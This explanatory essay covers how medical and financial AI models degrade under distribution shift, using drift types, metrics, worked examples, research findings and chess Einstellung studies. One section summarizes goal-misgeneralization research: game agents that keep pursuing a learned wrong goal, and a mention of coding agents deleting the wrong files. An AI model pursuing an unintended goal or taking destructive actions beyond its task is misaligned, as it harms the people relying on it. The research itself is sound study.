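# How AI systems that perform well in familiar conditions fail when conditions change: evidence from medicine and finance

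## What counts as a capability failure when conditions change

In March 2023, Israel's Clalit Health Services switched to a new laboratory test kit for lactate dehydrogenase (LDH), an enzyme that damaged tissue releases into the blood. LDH was one of 48 inputs to a model Clalit used to predict which of its chronically ill patients would need hospital care. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) describes how the model's LDH inputs then drifted away from the values in its training data, although nobody had changed the model.

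To build many of the AI systems used in medicine and finance, developers collect past cases with known outcomes, fit a model that predicts the outcome from the inputs, and test it on further cases of the same kind. A good score shows that the model works on such cases, but much less about how it will do with patients at another hospital, readings from a new instrument or prices in a market crisis. When a system fails under new conditions, outside observers see only that it used to be right and is now wrong. These failures have different causes, and a remedy for one can be useless or harmful for another.

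### Three forms of distribution shift

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the data developers used to build a system and the data it receives in use. Cases similar to the training data are called *in-distribution*, and all others are *out-of-distribution*. Statisticians write X for the inputs (age, blood values, income) and y for the outcome (death within a year, default on a loan). The joint distribution P(X, y) gives the frequency of every combination of inputs and outcome, and a shift is any change in it. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) reports that an expert group at the UK medicines regulator classifies shifts by which part of this distribution changes.

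In *covariate drift*, the distribution of the inputs, P(X), changes. Rotalinti and colleagues cite a software update to mammography equipment that slightly altered the images, after which an unchanged AI screening system recalled three times as many people for further tests. A lender would face the same kind of drift if its credit model, built on salaried applicants, began to receive applications from freelancers whose incomes vary from month to month.

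In *target drift*, the frequency of the outcome, P(y), changes, as when a recession raises loan defaults from 2 in 100 to 6 in 100. This can make a model's flags less accurate even when it distinguishes cases as well as before. Suppose a model flags 80% of the patients who will fall ill and wrongly flags 10% of those who will not. If 100 of every 1,000 patients fall ill, it flags 80 of them and 90 healthy patients, so 47% of its flags are right. If only 20 fall ill, it flags 16 of them and 98 healthy patients, so 14% are right.

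*Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* reports that hospital admissions and deaths became rarer between 2016 and 2021 among patients scored by a US Veterans Health Administration risk algorithm. Over the same period, a smaller share of the algorithm's high-risk flags proved correct, and a larger share of low-risk patients were wrongly flagged. A change in how often admissions and deaths occur need not, by itself, increase the share of low-risk patients wrongly flagged, and the study also found that the patients' characteristics had shifted.

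In *concept drift*, the probability of the outcome given the inputs, P(y|X), changes. After vaccination, patients of a given age were less likely to die from a COVID-19 infection. In lending, a missed payment is ordinarily a sign of financial distress, but not when a government lets every borrower suspend payments for six months.

In a hospital, one event can involve more than one of the three forms. Vaccination changed the relation between infection and death and also made the disease rarer. Rotalinti and colleagues class changes of measurement, such as a new LDH kit, as covariate drift, a change in the inputs, but the same reading can mean different things on different kits. *Challenges in the application of a mortality prediction model for COVID-19 patients* (2021) describes two LDH kits in common use, one with a normal range of 135 to 250 and the other 240 to 480. A reading of 300 is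 high on the first and normal on the second, so swapping those kits would also change the relation between the reading and the patient's risk. Rotalinti and colleagues warn that all three forms can produce the same fall in performance, so the fall alone does not show which form occurred.

### AUROC, calibration and external validation

Conditions can change without making a model worse. To find out whether it has become worse, researchers mostly use two measures and one kind of test.

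The *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For example, suppose a model gives risks of 0.8 and 0.4 to two patients who will fall ill, and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to three who will stay well. Of the six possible pairs of an ill patient and a well one, the model misranks only the pair with risks of 0.4 and 0.6. It ranks the other five correctly, so its AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

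*Calibration* is how closely predicted risks match actual frequencies. Of 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20%, about 20 should have the event. If 30 do, the ratio of observed to expected events is 1.5. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* uses this ratio to check a readmission model in daily use at Vanderbilt University Medical Center.

A model's calibration can get worse while its AUROC stays the same. If all five risks in the example are halved, the AUROC stays at 0.83 because the order of the patients does not change. The expected number of illnesses, which is the sum of the risks, drops from 2.2 to 1.1, but two patients still fall ill. A doctor who treats everyone with a risk above 0.5 would have treated two patients before the change and would now treat none. Rotalinti and colleagues note more generally that after the inputs change, a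 model may still rank patients correctly while the number above the treatment threshold changes considerably. A stable AUROC is therefore weak evidence that a system is still safe to use.

*External validation* means testing a finished model on data from a place or period that its developers did not use. When researchers in India tested a COVID-19 mortality model built elsewhere, it correctly predicted 22 of 25 deaths but only 62 of 95 survivals. They had to convert their LDH values because the kits differed, and they could only suggest possible reasons for the disappointing result, including access to care, the patients' age and sex, and population differences in normal blood values. External validation can reveal a drop in performance without explaining it. It also covers only the changes present in the new data. Clalit trained its model on records from January 2018 to January 2019, and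 the model did well on records from the following year, but that test could not show how it would handle a kit that arrived in 2023.

Some systems continue to perform well when conditions change. *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* followed a tool that predicts blood-culture results. The study covered a year from October 2021, while treatment protocols and COVID-19 restrictions were changing month by month. It included 328 cases of COVID-19, which was absent from the training data. The tool's average AUROC was 0.78, within the 0.75 to 0.81 range of its original validations.

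### Capability failure and goal misgeneralization

When performance falls, the cause may be a *capability failure*, in which the system attempts the intended task but does it badly, or *goal misgeneralization*, in which it stays competent under the new conditions but pursues the wrong aim.

The distinction comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error from rewards. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player gets past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers placed it elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end, generally going past the coin. They then made the end wall permeable to see what the agent was heading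 for. In all 114 runs in which it reached the wall, it passed through and kept moving right. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses the coin experiment to explain goal misgeneralization.

Langosco and colleagues distinguish capability failures from goal misgeneralization. An agent that dies or gets stuck on the way in a changed environment is a capability failure. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent earns low reward there because it continues to act capably but appears to optimize a reward other than the intended one. Their formal criterion compares two probabilities of the agent's path, τ. The first, p_agt(τ), is the probability of that path if the agent has a goal, averaged over possible goals. The second, p_dev(τ), is its probability if the agent is a mechanism without a goal, averaged over possible mechanisms. A low-reward path counts as goal misgeneralization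 if p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ). In a small grid world, the criterion distinguished the two failures, giving a probability of 0.9999 that the path to the wrong square came from a goal-directed agent and 0.07 for the path of an agent that got stuck. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the computation soon becomes intractable in larger environments.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) extends the idea beyond reinforcement learning and adds a condition. A failure counts as goal misgeneralization only if the system is capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little tuning would make it do the task well. Otherwise, it is a capability failure. One agent in the paper showed both kinds of failure. It had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When the researchers turned its visual input upside down, it got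 stuck near the edge of the map, which was a capability failure. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the failure was goal misgeneralization. The agent still avoided obstacles skilfully, but it followed the new partner, collected repeated penalties and scored worse than random movement would have.

The remedy depends on whether the system lacks capability or has the wrong goal. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, consider a system that plans with a learned model of how the world responds to its actions. A more accurate model would probably reduce capability failures, but if the system's goal is wrong, the same improvement makes the system better at reaching that goal.

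Outside games, capability failures are much harder to distinguish from goal misgeneralization. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, gives two reasons. Observers can see what a system does but not what goal, if any, it has learned, and a system with the wrong goal often just looks incompetent. Her example is a skin-cancer classifier that had learned to associate rulers in photographs with malignant tumours. It was competent at finding rulers but would do badly at finding cancer in more varied pictures. Shah and colleagues are willing to interpret such cases as goal misgeneralization, including a pneumonia classifier whose predictions depended partly on which hospital had taken the X-ray. Langosco and colleagues are more cautious and concede that the two failures are hard to tell apart in systems that only classify.

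Their caution seems right. A game agent takes a long series of actions, which can show skill at one thing alongside failure at another, whereas a risk model produces only a number, and it is easy to find some goal that the number serves perfectly. For example, one could call Clalit's model a competent predictor of what patients' risks would be if the old kit were still in use. This would even meet the tuning condition, since a small correction to one input would repair the model, but the description would be uninformative. Checking whether the errors are consistent does not help much either. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) splits a system's errors into a systematic part and a part that varies from run to run. A wrong goal should produce systematic errors, but so does a blood test on the wrong scale. Capability failure is therefore the better default description for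 models that output a score or a forecast. Agents that act over many steps provide more evidence, but even there, as *Scheming in the wild* (2026) observes of coding agents that delete the wrong files, there is no sharp line between misunderstanding instructions and pursuing a different objective.

### Lost, misapplied and apparent skill

Capability failures have more than one cause. One is a *lost skill*, a real competence that no longer helps. For example, a model may detect early disease from fine texture in scans. If the hospital then buys a lower-resolution scanner, the images no longer show that texture, so the model can't use its skill.

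A *misapplied skill* is a learned habit that itself causes the error, so that a less trained system or person would do better. If a model has learned that an LDH of 300 means danger and the laboratory switches to a test kit on which 300 is normal, the model will flag healthy people as in danger, and a simpler rule that ignores LDH will do better. Similarly, a trading program that learned to buy after every fall during a long rising market will lose more in a crash than an investor who does nothing.

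*Apparent skill* is a good test score that came from leaked answers, memory or luck rather than real ability. A language model that "predicts" share prices from before its *training cutoff*, the date its training data ends, may be reproducing prices from that data. Luck can produce good scores when a developer tests many methods. Of 1,000 trading rules that guess the market's direction each month by coin toss, about 19 will be right in at least ten months out of twelve, and a developer who reports only the best one will appear to have found a skilful rule.

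Two tests separate these cases. One compares the system with a simpler method under the same change, and the other retests the system on fresh data from the old conditions. The invented figures below assume a simple rule that is right 70% of the time under any conditions.

| | Score on the original test | After the change | New cases, old conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rival | 70% | 70% | 70% |
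| Lost skill | 90% | about 70% | 90% |
| Misapplied skill | 90% | 50% | 90% |
| Apparent skill | 90% | 70% or lower | 70% or lower |

A system with a lost skill loses its advantage over the rival but does not fall clearly below it, whereas a system that misapplies a skill does. Both recover when the old conditions return. A system with only apparent skill does not, because it never had the skill. The last column uses new cases because a model that memorized its test would keep scoring 90% on that same test.

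The ruler classifier shows how to use the comparisons to settle a doubtful case. The ruler is a *spurious feature*, a signal that goes with the right answer in the training data but may not do so elsewhere. If doctors in the original clinic keep placing rulers beside suspicious lesions, the classifier will do well on next month's patients there too, so it has a skill, though an unimpressive one. It misapplies that skill elsewhere by continuing to react to rulers, and that is why it fails.

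The comparison with a rival works only if the rival does not rely on the same signal that the change has spoiled. Otherwise both will fail, and a skill that the system still has but misapplies will look like one it has lost. The other comparison requires the old conditions, which seldom return by themselves. *Deployment of a Robust and Explainable Mortality Prediction Model* (2023) reports one case in which they did, at least in part: patients' lactate and albumin values differed significantly from the training data in 2021, during the pandemic, but no longer did in 2023. When old conditions don't return, developers can test on old cases they have held back. They must also test the same version of the model, since retraining it between tests would spoil the comparison.

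### Why medicine and finance

False positives and false negatives both cause harm in medicine and finance. A diagnostic model misses more cases if it becomes less sensitive, and sends more healthy people for unnecessary tests and treatments if it becomes less specific. A lender with a faulty model turns away good borrowers or takes on bad ones, and because the same model scores every applicant, its mistakes affect many applications at once.

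Conditions also keep changing. Hospitals replace scanners, revise diagnostic criteria and take in different patients. In markets, traders who notice a profitable pattern act on it, and their trading may remove the pattern.

These failures are hard to catch because the true outcomes become known late or not at all. Noori and colleagues point out that many clinical outcomes occur months or years after a prediction and are often recorded at another institution. For this reason, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, consider it impractical to wait for a measured decline before updating a model, and they monitor for shifts without using outcomes. Clalit also noticed its new kit by monitoring the inputs. Monitoring inputs gives early warning of a shift, but it cannot show whether the predictions have become worse.

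Acting on a prediction can also make it harder to tell whether the prediction was right. If a correct sepsis alert leads to early antibiotics and the patient recovers, the alert may look like a false alarm. A lender's mistaken rejections, by contrast, can go unnoticed because rejected applicants never get the chance to show that they would have repaid.

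## Theory: why a better fit can do worse after a change

A system can misapply a skill even when its developers made no mistake. A small calculation shows how a model can fail at the next hospital because it makes the best possible use of its training data.

### The hospital marker

Suppose a model predicts whether each patient is ill, and half of them are. It receives two yes-or-no inputs. One is a sign of the disease, such as a shadow on a scan, which matches the diagnosis 80% of the time in every hospital. The other is a hospital marker, such as which of two scanners was used. In the training hospital, doctors send the sickest patients to one scanner, so the marker matches the diagnosis 95% of the time. At the next hospital, staff assign the scanners differently, and the marker matches only 30% of the time. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the two inputs are statistically independent.

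The best way to combine independent evidence is to add log-odds. An input that is right with probability p has a weight of ln(p/(1−p)), which is ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 for the marker and ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39 for the sign. When the marker indicates illness and the sign indicates health, the patient is ill with a probability of 83%. When the marker indicates health and the sign indicates illness, the patient is healthy with the same probability. The best rule for the training hospital is therefore to always use the marker's answer, because the sign either agrees with it or has too little weight to change it.

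| Of 1,000 patients | Training hospital | New hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Marker and sign both right | 760 | 240 |
| Only the marker right | 190 | 60 |
| Only the sign right | 40 | 560 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 140 |
| Correct answers from following the marker | 950 | 300 |
| Correct answers from following the sign | 800 | 800 |

The trained rule scores 95% before the move and 30% after it, while the plain rule stays at 80%. This is not overfitting in the usual sense of learning the accidents of a small sample. A million more patients from the first hospital would only confirm that the marker is the better guide there. (The result does depend on how common the disease is. If fewer than about 17% of patients were ill, the best rule would diagnose illness only when both inputs pointed to it.)

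A model that reports probabilities would also be overconfident. It would give a patient with the marker but not the sign an 83% risk of illness, but only about 10% of such patients at the new hospital are ill. Its AUROC would fall from 0.98 to 0.43, which is worse than guessing, while a model using only the sign would still score 0.80.

If the marker agrees with the diagnosis in a share q of the new cases, the trained rule is right in the same share. The plain rule, which relies on the sign, is still right for 80% of patients, so the trained rule does worse than the plain rule once q falls below 80%. At 85%, the trained rule is less accurate than it was before the change but still more accurate than the plain rule. At 50%, the marker is useless, though not misleading, and the trained rule does no better than guessing.

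The same arithmetic applies to models that rely only partly on the marker. Suppose a model follows the marker in a share w of the conflicts and the sign in the rest. Its accuracy is 0.80 + 0.15w in the training hospital and 0.80 + (q − 0.80)w in the new one. With q at 30%, a model that gains one percentage point in the training hospital by relying more on the marker loses more than three in the new one, so the models that do better in training do worse after the move. With q at 90%, the models that do better in training also do better after the move. Both patterns occur in real data, and researchers disagree about how common each is.

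Simulations show the same pattern. In *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a classifier could use an object's shape, which determined the label, or its colour, which matched the label with probability p in training and 1 − p in the test. As p rose from 0.5 to 0.98, training accuracy approached 99% and test accuracy fell to 14%. A rule that used only shape stayed near 85% throughout.

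In the marker example, the model relies on the marker because it is the more accurate input. But models also rely on spurious features in easy tasks where one would expect them to succeed without them. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) traces this reliance, for simple linear classifiers, to two kinds of imbalance that a spurious correlation creates in the training data, one geometric and one statistical. A developer therefore can't assume that a model will ignore a marker just because the true signs are sufficient.

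### A ceiling on the error in the new setting

Learning theory has a general result about such moves, a bound that Shai Ben-David and colleagues published in 2010. For any rule h in the class of rules that a developer considers,

error_new(h) ≤ error_old(h) + ½d + λ

The first term on the right is the rule's error on the old data. The second, ½d, measures how far the inputs have moved. It is the largest difference, across all pairs of rules in the class, between how often the two rules disagree on the old data and how often they disagree on the new data. Calculating it requires inputs but no diagnoses. The last term, λ, is the lowest total error, old plus new, that any single rule in the class can achieve. It is small if some rule works well in both places, and calculating it requires outcomes from the new setting.

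In a class that contains only the marker rule and the sign rule, the two rules disagree on 23% of patients before the move and 62% after it, so ½d is 0.39. The sign rule has the lowest combined error, with 0.20 in each hospital, so λ is 0.40. The bound for the marker rule is 0.05 + 0.39 + 0.40 = 0.84, and the rule's actual error is 0.70. The bound for the sign rule is 0.20 + 0.39 + 0.40 = 0.99, and its actual error is 0.20.

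So the bound holds for both rules, but it sets a lower ceiling on error for the rule that fails. This depends little on the numbers chosen. The terms ½d and λ are the same for every rule in the class, so the bound always ranks rules by their error before the move, and the move has reversed that ranking.

The ceiling limits the new error but does not predict it. A low ceiling is reassuring, since if the three terms were 0.03 each, the new error could not exceed 9%. When the ceiling is high, the rule may fail badly or not at all. Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023) point out in *Accuracy on the Curve* that the ceiling becomes looser as the shift grows, which is when a hospital would most want guidance.

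### Are models that do better at home also better elsewhere?

In theory, models that are more accurate in familiar conditions can be either more or less accurate after a change, so the question is which happens in practice. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found a strong positive relation between the two accuracies for a wide range of models and shifts, including satellite images and new versions of standard photograph collections. If that held everywhere, a developer could concentrate on improving accuracy on the familiar test and expect it to improve elsewhere too.

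The relationship between accuracy on old data and accuracy on new data is stronger for some data sets than for others. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, fitted straight lines to the rescaled accuracies of large collections of neural networks and reported R², the share of the variation in new-data accuracy that old-data accuracy accounts for. R² was 0.998 for satellite images and 0.997 for a remake of the photograph collection ImageNet. It was 0.263 for Camelyon17, the data set closest to medical practice of the three. Camelyon17 contains microscope images of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals, and the task is to recognize tumours at a hospital that supplied no training images.

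In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2023), Teney, Lin and colleagues took ten networks that the data set's creators had trained on Camelyon17 from different random starting points. They retrained only the last layer of each network for one to ten passes through the data, and repeated this with ten random seeds. For nearly every network, more passes raised accuracy on the familiar hospitals and lowered it on a new one.

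The effect was small among these ordinarily trained models, spanning about two percentage points on each measure. For one network, accuracy ranged from roughly 96% to 98% on familiar hospitals and from 80% to 82% on a new one. To make the pattern easier to see, Teney and colleagues also trained sets of 24 last layers together, with a penalty whenever two of them relied on the same features. The resulting models covered a much wider range. As their accuracy on familiar hospitals increased, accuracy on the new one rose to a peak and then fell. Few developers would deploy most of these deliberately varied models, so they show what is possible with the data more than what a hospital is likely to buy. The trade-off is also not inevitable on this task, since Teney and colleagues acknowledge that the best methods for Camelyon17, which build in knowledge of the task, beat their models on both measures.

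They then applied standard training methods to five other data sets and found inverse relations in four, to varying degrees. One was an artificial set of bird pictures in which the link between bird and background reverses between training and test, much as the marker does. Another contained abstracts of scientific papers from different periods. The relation was mostly positive for models that predicted readmission using hospital records from different periods.

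One explanation for why earlier studies missed the inverse cases was that common benchmarks contain only mild shifts. Teney and colleagues add that researchers had compared too narrow a selection of models. When they plotted only their own models trained for ten passes, with all ten networks together, the inverse pattern disappeared. Researchers who discard every model without an excellent score in familiar conditions cannot find out whether any of those models would have done better elsewhere.

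Mistakes in the training labels can also reverse the relation. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region of the world was correlated with the label. With clean labels, models that did better in familiar conditions also did better in changed ones. When the researchers corrupted labels with a probability of 0.5 and trained the networks until they fitted every training image, the relation became negative. When they stopped training short of a perfect fit, the relation was weaker but still positive. They saw the same reversal on coloured handwritten digits as label noise increased. In these experiments, the spurious correlation alone did not make the relation negative.

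The explanation has to do with memorizing. True features cannot account for a wrong label, so a network that must fit it anyway has to use irrelevant details of that particular case. After training on many wrong labels, the network gives a little weight to a great many irrelevant features, and a shift that moves them all can overwhelm the true signal. For a linear classifier, Sanyal and colleagues proved that a case the model puts in the positive class will fall on the wrong side after the shift with a probability of at least 1 − e^(−Γ), where

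Γ = k(τγ − C/k)² / (2σ²M²)

Here k is the number of irrelevant features the model uses, and τ and M are the smallest and largest weights on them. The shift pushes against those weights with strength γ and has random spread σ. C is the highest score the model gives to any case, and the result applies when C is no more than τγk. Suppose every weight is 0.1, γ and σ are both 1, and C is 5. The chance of an error is then at least 57% with 60 irrelevant features and at least 99.6% with 80.

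More data can make this worse, because a larger set with the same share of wrong labels contains more of them to memorize. In a simulation with noisy labels, Sanyal and colleagues found that a larger training set raised accuracy on familiar data but lowered it on shifted data. Medical records contain wrong diagnoses, though few collections are probably as noisy as the data in the satellite experiment. A small regression model cannot memorize thousands of errors, so the danger is mainly in large networks that developers train to fit their data perfectly.

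### Equal test scores, different behaviour in use

In the Camelyon17 experiments, the networks' random starting points had a much larger effect on accuracy at the test hospital than the inverse relation did. The ten networks had the same design and training data and differed only in their starting point. They reached similar accuracy on familiar hospitals, but on the test hospital the plotted accuracies range from 45% to 70% for some networks and from 65% to 90% for another.

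*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models with equally strong results on held-out data from the training setting. Developers often treat such models as interchangeable. The published version (2022) draws examples from medical imaging and from risk prediction with electronic health records, among other fields. Google Research's *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* notes that behaviour in use can vary from one training run to the next, even after developers have dealt with more familiar causes of failure, such as poor data or a training task that doesn't match the real one.

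The same problem arises in the marker example if we change the marker's agreement with the diagnosis in training to 80%, the same as the sign's. The two weights are then equal, and a model scores 80% in training whichever input it follows when they conflict. Since the training data don't favour either input, the random seed may determine which one the model follows. After the move, a model that follows the sign still scores 80%, but one that follows the marker scores 30%.

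Underspecification and an inverse relation call for different responses. With underspecification, the good and bad models score about the same on the familiar test, but further evidence, such as a small sample from a second hospital, can separate them. Choosing the better model then does not lower the familiar score. With an inverse relation, the worse model scores higher on the familiar test, so a developer has to accept a lower score there to get a better result elsewhere. Judging by the sizes of the two effects in Camelyon17, underspecification was by far the greater risk in that dataset.

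### What averages can hide

New data are rarely uniform. Suppose 80% of the new patients attend hospitals where the marker still works and 20% attend hospitals where it agrees only 30% of the time. Overall, the marker agrees 82% of the time, just above the break-even point. A study that pooled these patients would find that better-trained models do better on new data, even though they would do worse for a fifth of the patients.

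Liang and colleagues looked for this pattern by training 500 models on each of six data sets. Typically, a majority group made up 90% of the training data and a minority group 10%, while the test set contained equal numbers of each. Minority accuracy followed a curve when plotted against majority accuracy, and in some stretches it fell steadily as majority accuracy rose. The curve was more pronounced where the training data contained stronger spurious correlations. Overall accuracy on data like the training set can rise even when minority accuracy falls. For example, if a new version of a model gains three points on the majority and loses five on the minority, its accuracy on such data rises by 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 5 = 2.2 points, but its accuracy on the balanced test set falls by one point.

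Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) challenge the positive relation most directly in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*. They trained 1,800 models to recognize chest X-rays with any abnormal finding, using four public collections, and tested them on 71,433 images from a fifth. Across models, accuracy on familiar images and accuracy on new ones had a correlation of 0.85. They then used an algorithm to search for the subset of new images with the lowest correlation, and checked the result on models not used in the search. The correlation was −0.83 on a subset of 50,000 images, 70% of the total, compared with 0.85 on random subsets of the same size.

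The results for Camelyon17 are mixed. With one hospital as the new setting, the correlation was 0.99 over all images. On a selected 30,000 images it was −0.90, and a measure based only on the models' rank order was −0.50. With another hospital, the correlation was −0.62 on a selected 60,000 images, but the rank measure was +0.28. A few unusual models may have produced that negative correlation.

These subsets need careful interpretation because they were selected for the same property that was then reported. Testing on separate models rules out a fluke of particular models, but it doesn't show that the images come from a group of patients a doctor would recognize. The X-ray subset contained somewhat more of one class of pleural conditions, 68% against 61% overall, and its mix of sex and race also differed. No one has described what the selected tissue images share. Wrong labels could explain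 part of the pattern, since a better model will contradict them more often, but they can hardly account for 70% of a collection. The correlation of −0.83 means that better models did consistently worse on those images, but it doesn't measure how much worse.

Salaudeen and colleagues first wrote that the positive relation is "often" an artifact of pooling different cases. In the published abstract, they wrote only that it can be, and the evidence supports this weaker claim.

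*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) avoids the selection problem because the researchers planted the spurious cue themselves. They trained text classifiers on data in which a cue about an actor was correlated with the correct label. Standard training gave 87% accuracy when the cue agreed with the label and 57% when it contradicted it. Invariant risk minimization, a method that penalizes reliance on unstable cues, gave 73% and 67%. Standard training had the higher average across these two conditions and a third without the cue, 73% to 70%, so choosing by the average alone would favor the model that is less accurate when the cue misleads.

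Success in one new setting is also weak evidence of success in the next. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) compared how a language model performed on several shifted test sets for the same kind of reasoning task. After allowing for performance on familiar data, it found no clear tendency for good results on one set to go with good results on another. A hospital therefore has reason not to treat a successful external validation elsewhere as a substitute for a local one. Even on a single test, an unchanged average can hide changes in individual answers. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) reports this pattern in language models when irrelevant text accompanies the question. If ten answers in a hundred go from right to wrong and ten others from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same.

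### What theory can establish about a deployed system

The marker example shows that an excellent test score, a large training set and a correct training procedure do not together guarantee that a system will beat a simple rule after a change. Whether it does depends on how much the system relies on a signal and how well that signal holds up in the new setting. Evaluators can study the system's reliance on a signal before deployment, for example by altering the signal in test cases and seeing whether the answers change. But analysis of the old data alone cannot show how well the signal will hold up in a new hospital or market.

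The new inputs alone will not supply it either. At a hypothetical second destination, the marker agrees with the diagnosis 80% of the time and the sign's agreement has dropped to 30%. The marker and the sign conflict for 62% of patients in both places, and each combination of the two inputs is as common in one place as in the other. A monitoring system that received only inputs would therefore record the same data at both. Yet the trained rule is right for 30% of patients at the first destination and 80% at the second.

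Any method that predicts accuracy without outcomes must therefore assume something about the change. Baek and colleagues accept this. Their method uses the rate at which pairs of networks give the same answer, which requires no diagnoses. Where the positive relation held, it predicted the error on new data to within two percentage points on average. On Camelyon17, where accuracy did not follow a line, agreement between networks didn't either, which can warn users that the prediction is unreliable. But Liang and colleagues found that predictions of this kind are systematically too optimistic when the training data contain spurious correlations. The marker example shows how this can happen. Two models that both follow the marker still agree on every patient after the move, when seven in ten of their answers are wrong.

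Outcomes from the new setting remove the ambiguity, and few are needed when the failure is severe. Among 20 patients with confirmed diagnoses, the trained rule would be right for about 6 at the first destination and about 16 at the second. Detecting a fall in accuracy from 80% to 75% would take several hundred patients.

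## Laboratory experiments on human experts

In the hospital example, the trained rule did worse than the plain one because it relied on a signal that had worked very well before the move. Psychologists have looked for the same pattern in people. They teach one group a method, then give that group and an untaught group a problem that the method cannot solve. The American psychologist Abraham Luchins did this in 1942 with water-jug puzzles.

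### The water jugs

*Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones* (Bilalić and McLeod, 2014) describes a puzzle in which a person must measure out exactly 100 units of water using jugs that hold 21, 127 and 3 units. The solution is to fill the 127-unit jug, then use it to fill the 21-unit jug once and the 3-unit jug twice, which leaves 127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100. Luchins gave people five puzzles that this method solves, followed by puzzles that also had a shortcut, such as measuring 20 units with jugs of 23, 49 and 3. The practised method still works, since 49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20, but the shortcut is 23 − 3.

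The practised method did not work on the puzzle that followed these. In the version on DePaul University's page *The water jar problem (Luchins, 1942)*, the jugs hold 28, 76 and 3 units and the target is 25. The practised method leaves 42 units, but filling the first jug and pouring off 3 leaves 25.

*Inflexibility of Experts* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008) reports that over 80% of the participants missed the shortcut when both methods worked, and 64% failed the puzzle that the practised method could not solve. In a control group that had skipped the five introductory puzzles, only 5% failed it. Psychologists call this the *Einstellung effect* (from a German word for a mental set), in which a familiar solution comes to mind and blocks a better one.

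Missing the shortcut did little harm, because the longer method still gave the right amount of water and looking for a better one takes time. Failing the last puzzle was more serious. Only 36% of the practised group solved it, compared with 95% of the controls, who had less training. This indicates that the practised group was misapplying a skill.

Experts, however, have years of practice on varied cases, not just five puzzles. That practice might make a habit harder to drop, or it might give them more alternatives to it.

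### Chess players and the smothered mate

Chess is convenient for testing this because each player has a numerical rating based on results against other players. The scale has a mean of 1500 and a standard deviation of 200, so a player rated 2100 is three standard deviations above average.

Pertti Saariluoma adapted the jug design to chess in 1990. According to Bilalić and colleagues, he first gave players four positions that they could win by smothered mate, a well-known sequence in which the attacker sacrifices the queen so that an enemy piece blocks the king's escape. The next position allowed smothered mate and two shorter wins, but 10 of the 12 players missed both shorter wins. Half the players then practised one of the shorter wins and half the other. When they saw the position again, they found the win they had just practised and overlooked the other.

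In another experiment, Saariluoma compared two matched groups of six players. When a familiar solution was available, players chose it 67% of the time and the best solution only 11% of the time. When he moved one piece so that the familiar solution no longer worked, 69% of players found the best one.

These results left several questions open. Saariluoma had asked the players to find a checkmate as fast as possible, which discouraged them from looking for a better one. He had not checked whether those who missed the better solution would have found it without the distraction. Few of the participants were strong players, and the two who avoided the effect were a master and a grandmaster.

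Bilalić and colleagues redesigned the experiment to answer these questions. They showed 34 chess experts a position with two wins: a smothered mate in five moves and a less familiar mate in three. They asked the players to find the shortest win while thinking aloud, with no time limit. Players who missed the three-move win then saw a second board, on which one bishop stood elsewhere, so that only the three-move win still worked. A separate group of 24 weaker players saw only the second board.

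| Players | Standard deviations above average | Found the short win, smothered mate possible | Found the short win, smothered mate impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters | 5.5 | 100% | – |
| International masters | 5 | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | 4 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate masters | 3 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | 2 | – | 63% |
| Class B | 1 | – | 13% |
| Class C | 0 | – | 0% |

Every expert who had missed the short win on the first board found it on the second, where the smothered mate no longer worked, but the familiar solution still distracted players. In *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet report that experts who had seen the first board took 78 seconds to solve the second, while experts of similar strength who saw only the second took 37.

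To measure the effect, the researchers looked for weaker players who did about as well without the distraction as the experts did with it. International masters matched class A players, masters matched class B players and candidate masters matched class C players. In each case, the familiar solution had lowered the experts' performance by about three standard deviations of skill. In an ordinary game, an average player has practically no chance against someone that much stronger.

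These matches are rough because the groups were small. The 50% figure represents three of six international masters, and the 13% figure one of eight class B players. The match at the bottom of the table is the weakest, because both groups scored zero, which shows only that the task was too hard for them. Another experiment gives better support. Bilalić and colleagues gave 36 other experts a set of positions and asked simply for the best move. On four of these positions, international masters and grandmasters succeeded 92% of the time, masters 69% and candidate masters 35%. The weaker players, who saw the same positions without the familiar solution, scored 91%, 66% and 47%. The gap in skill was again about three standard deviations.

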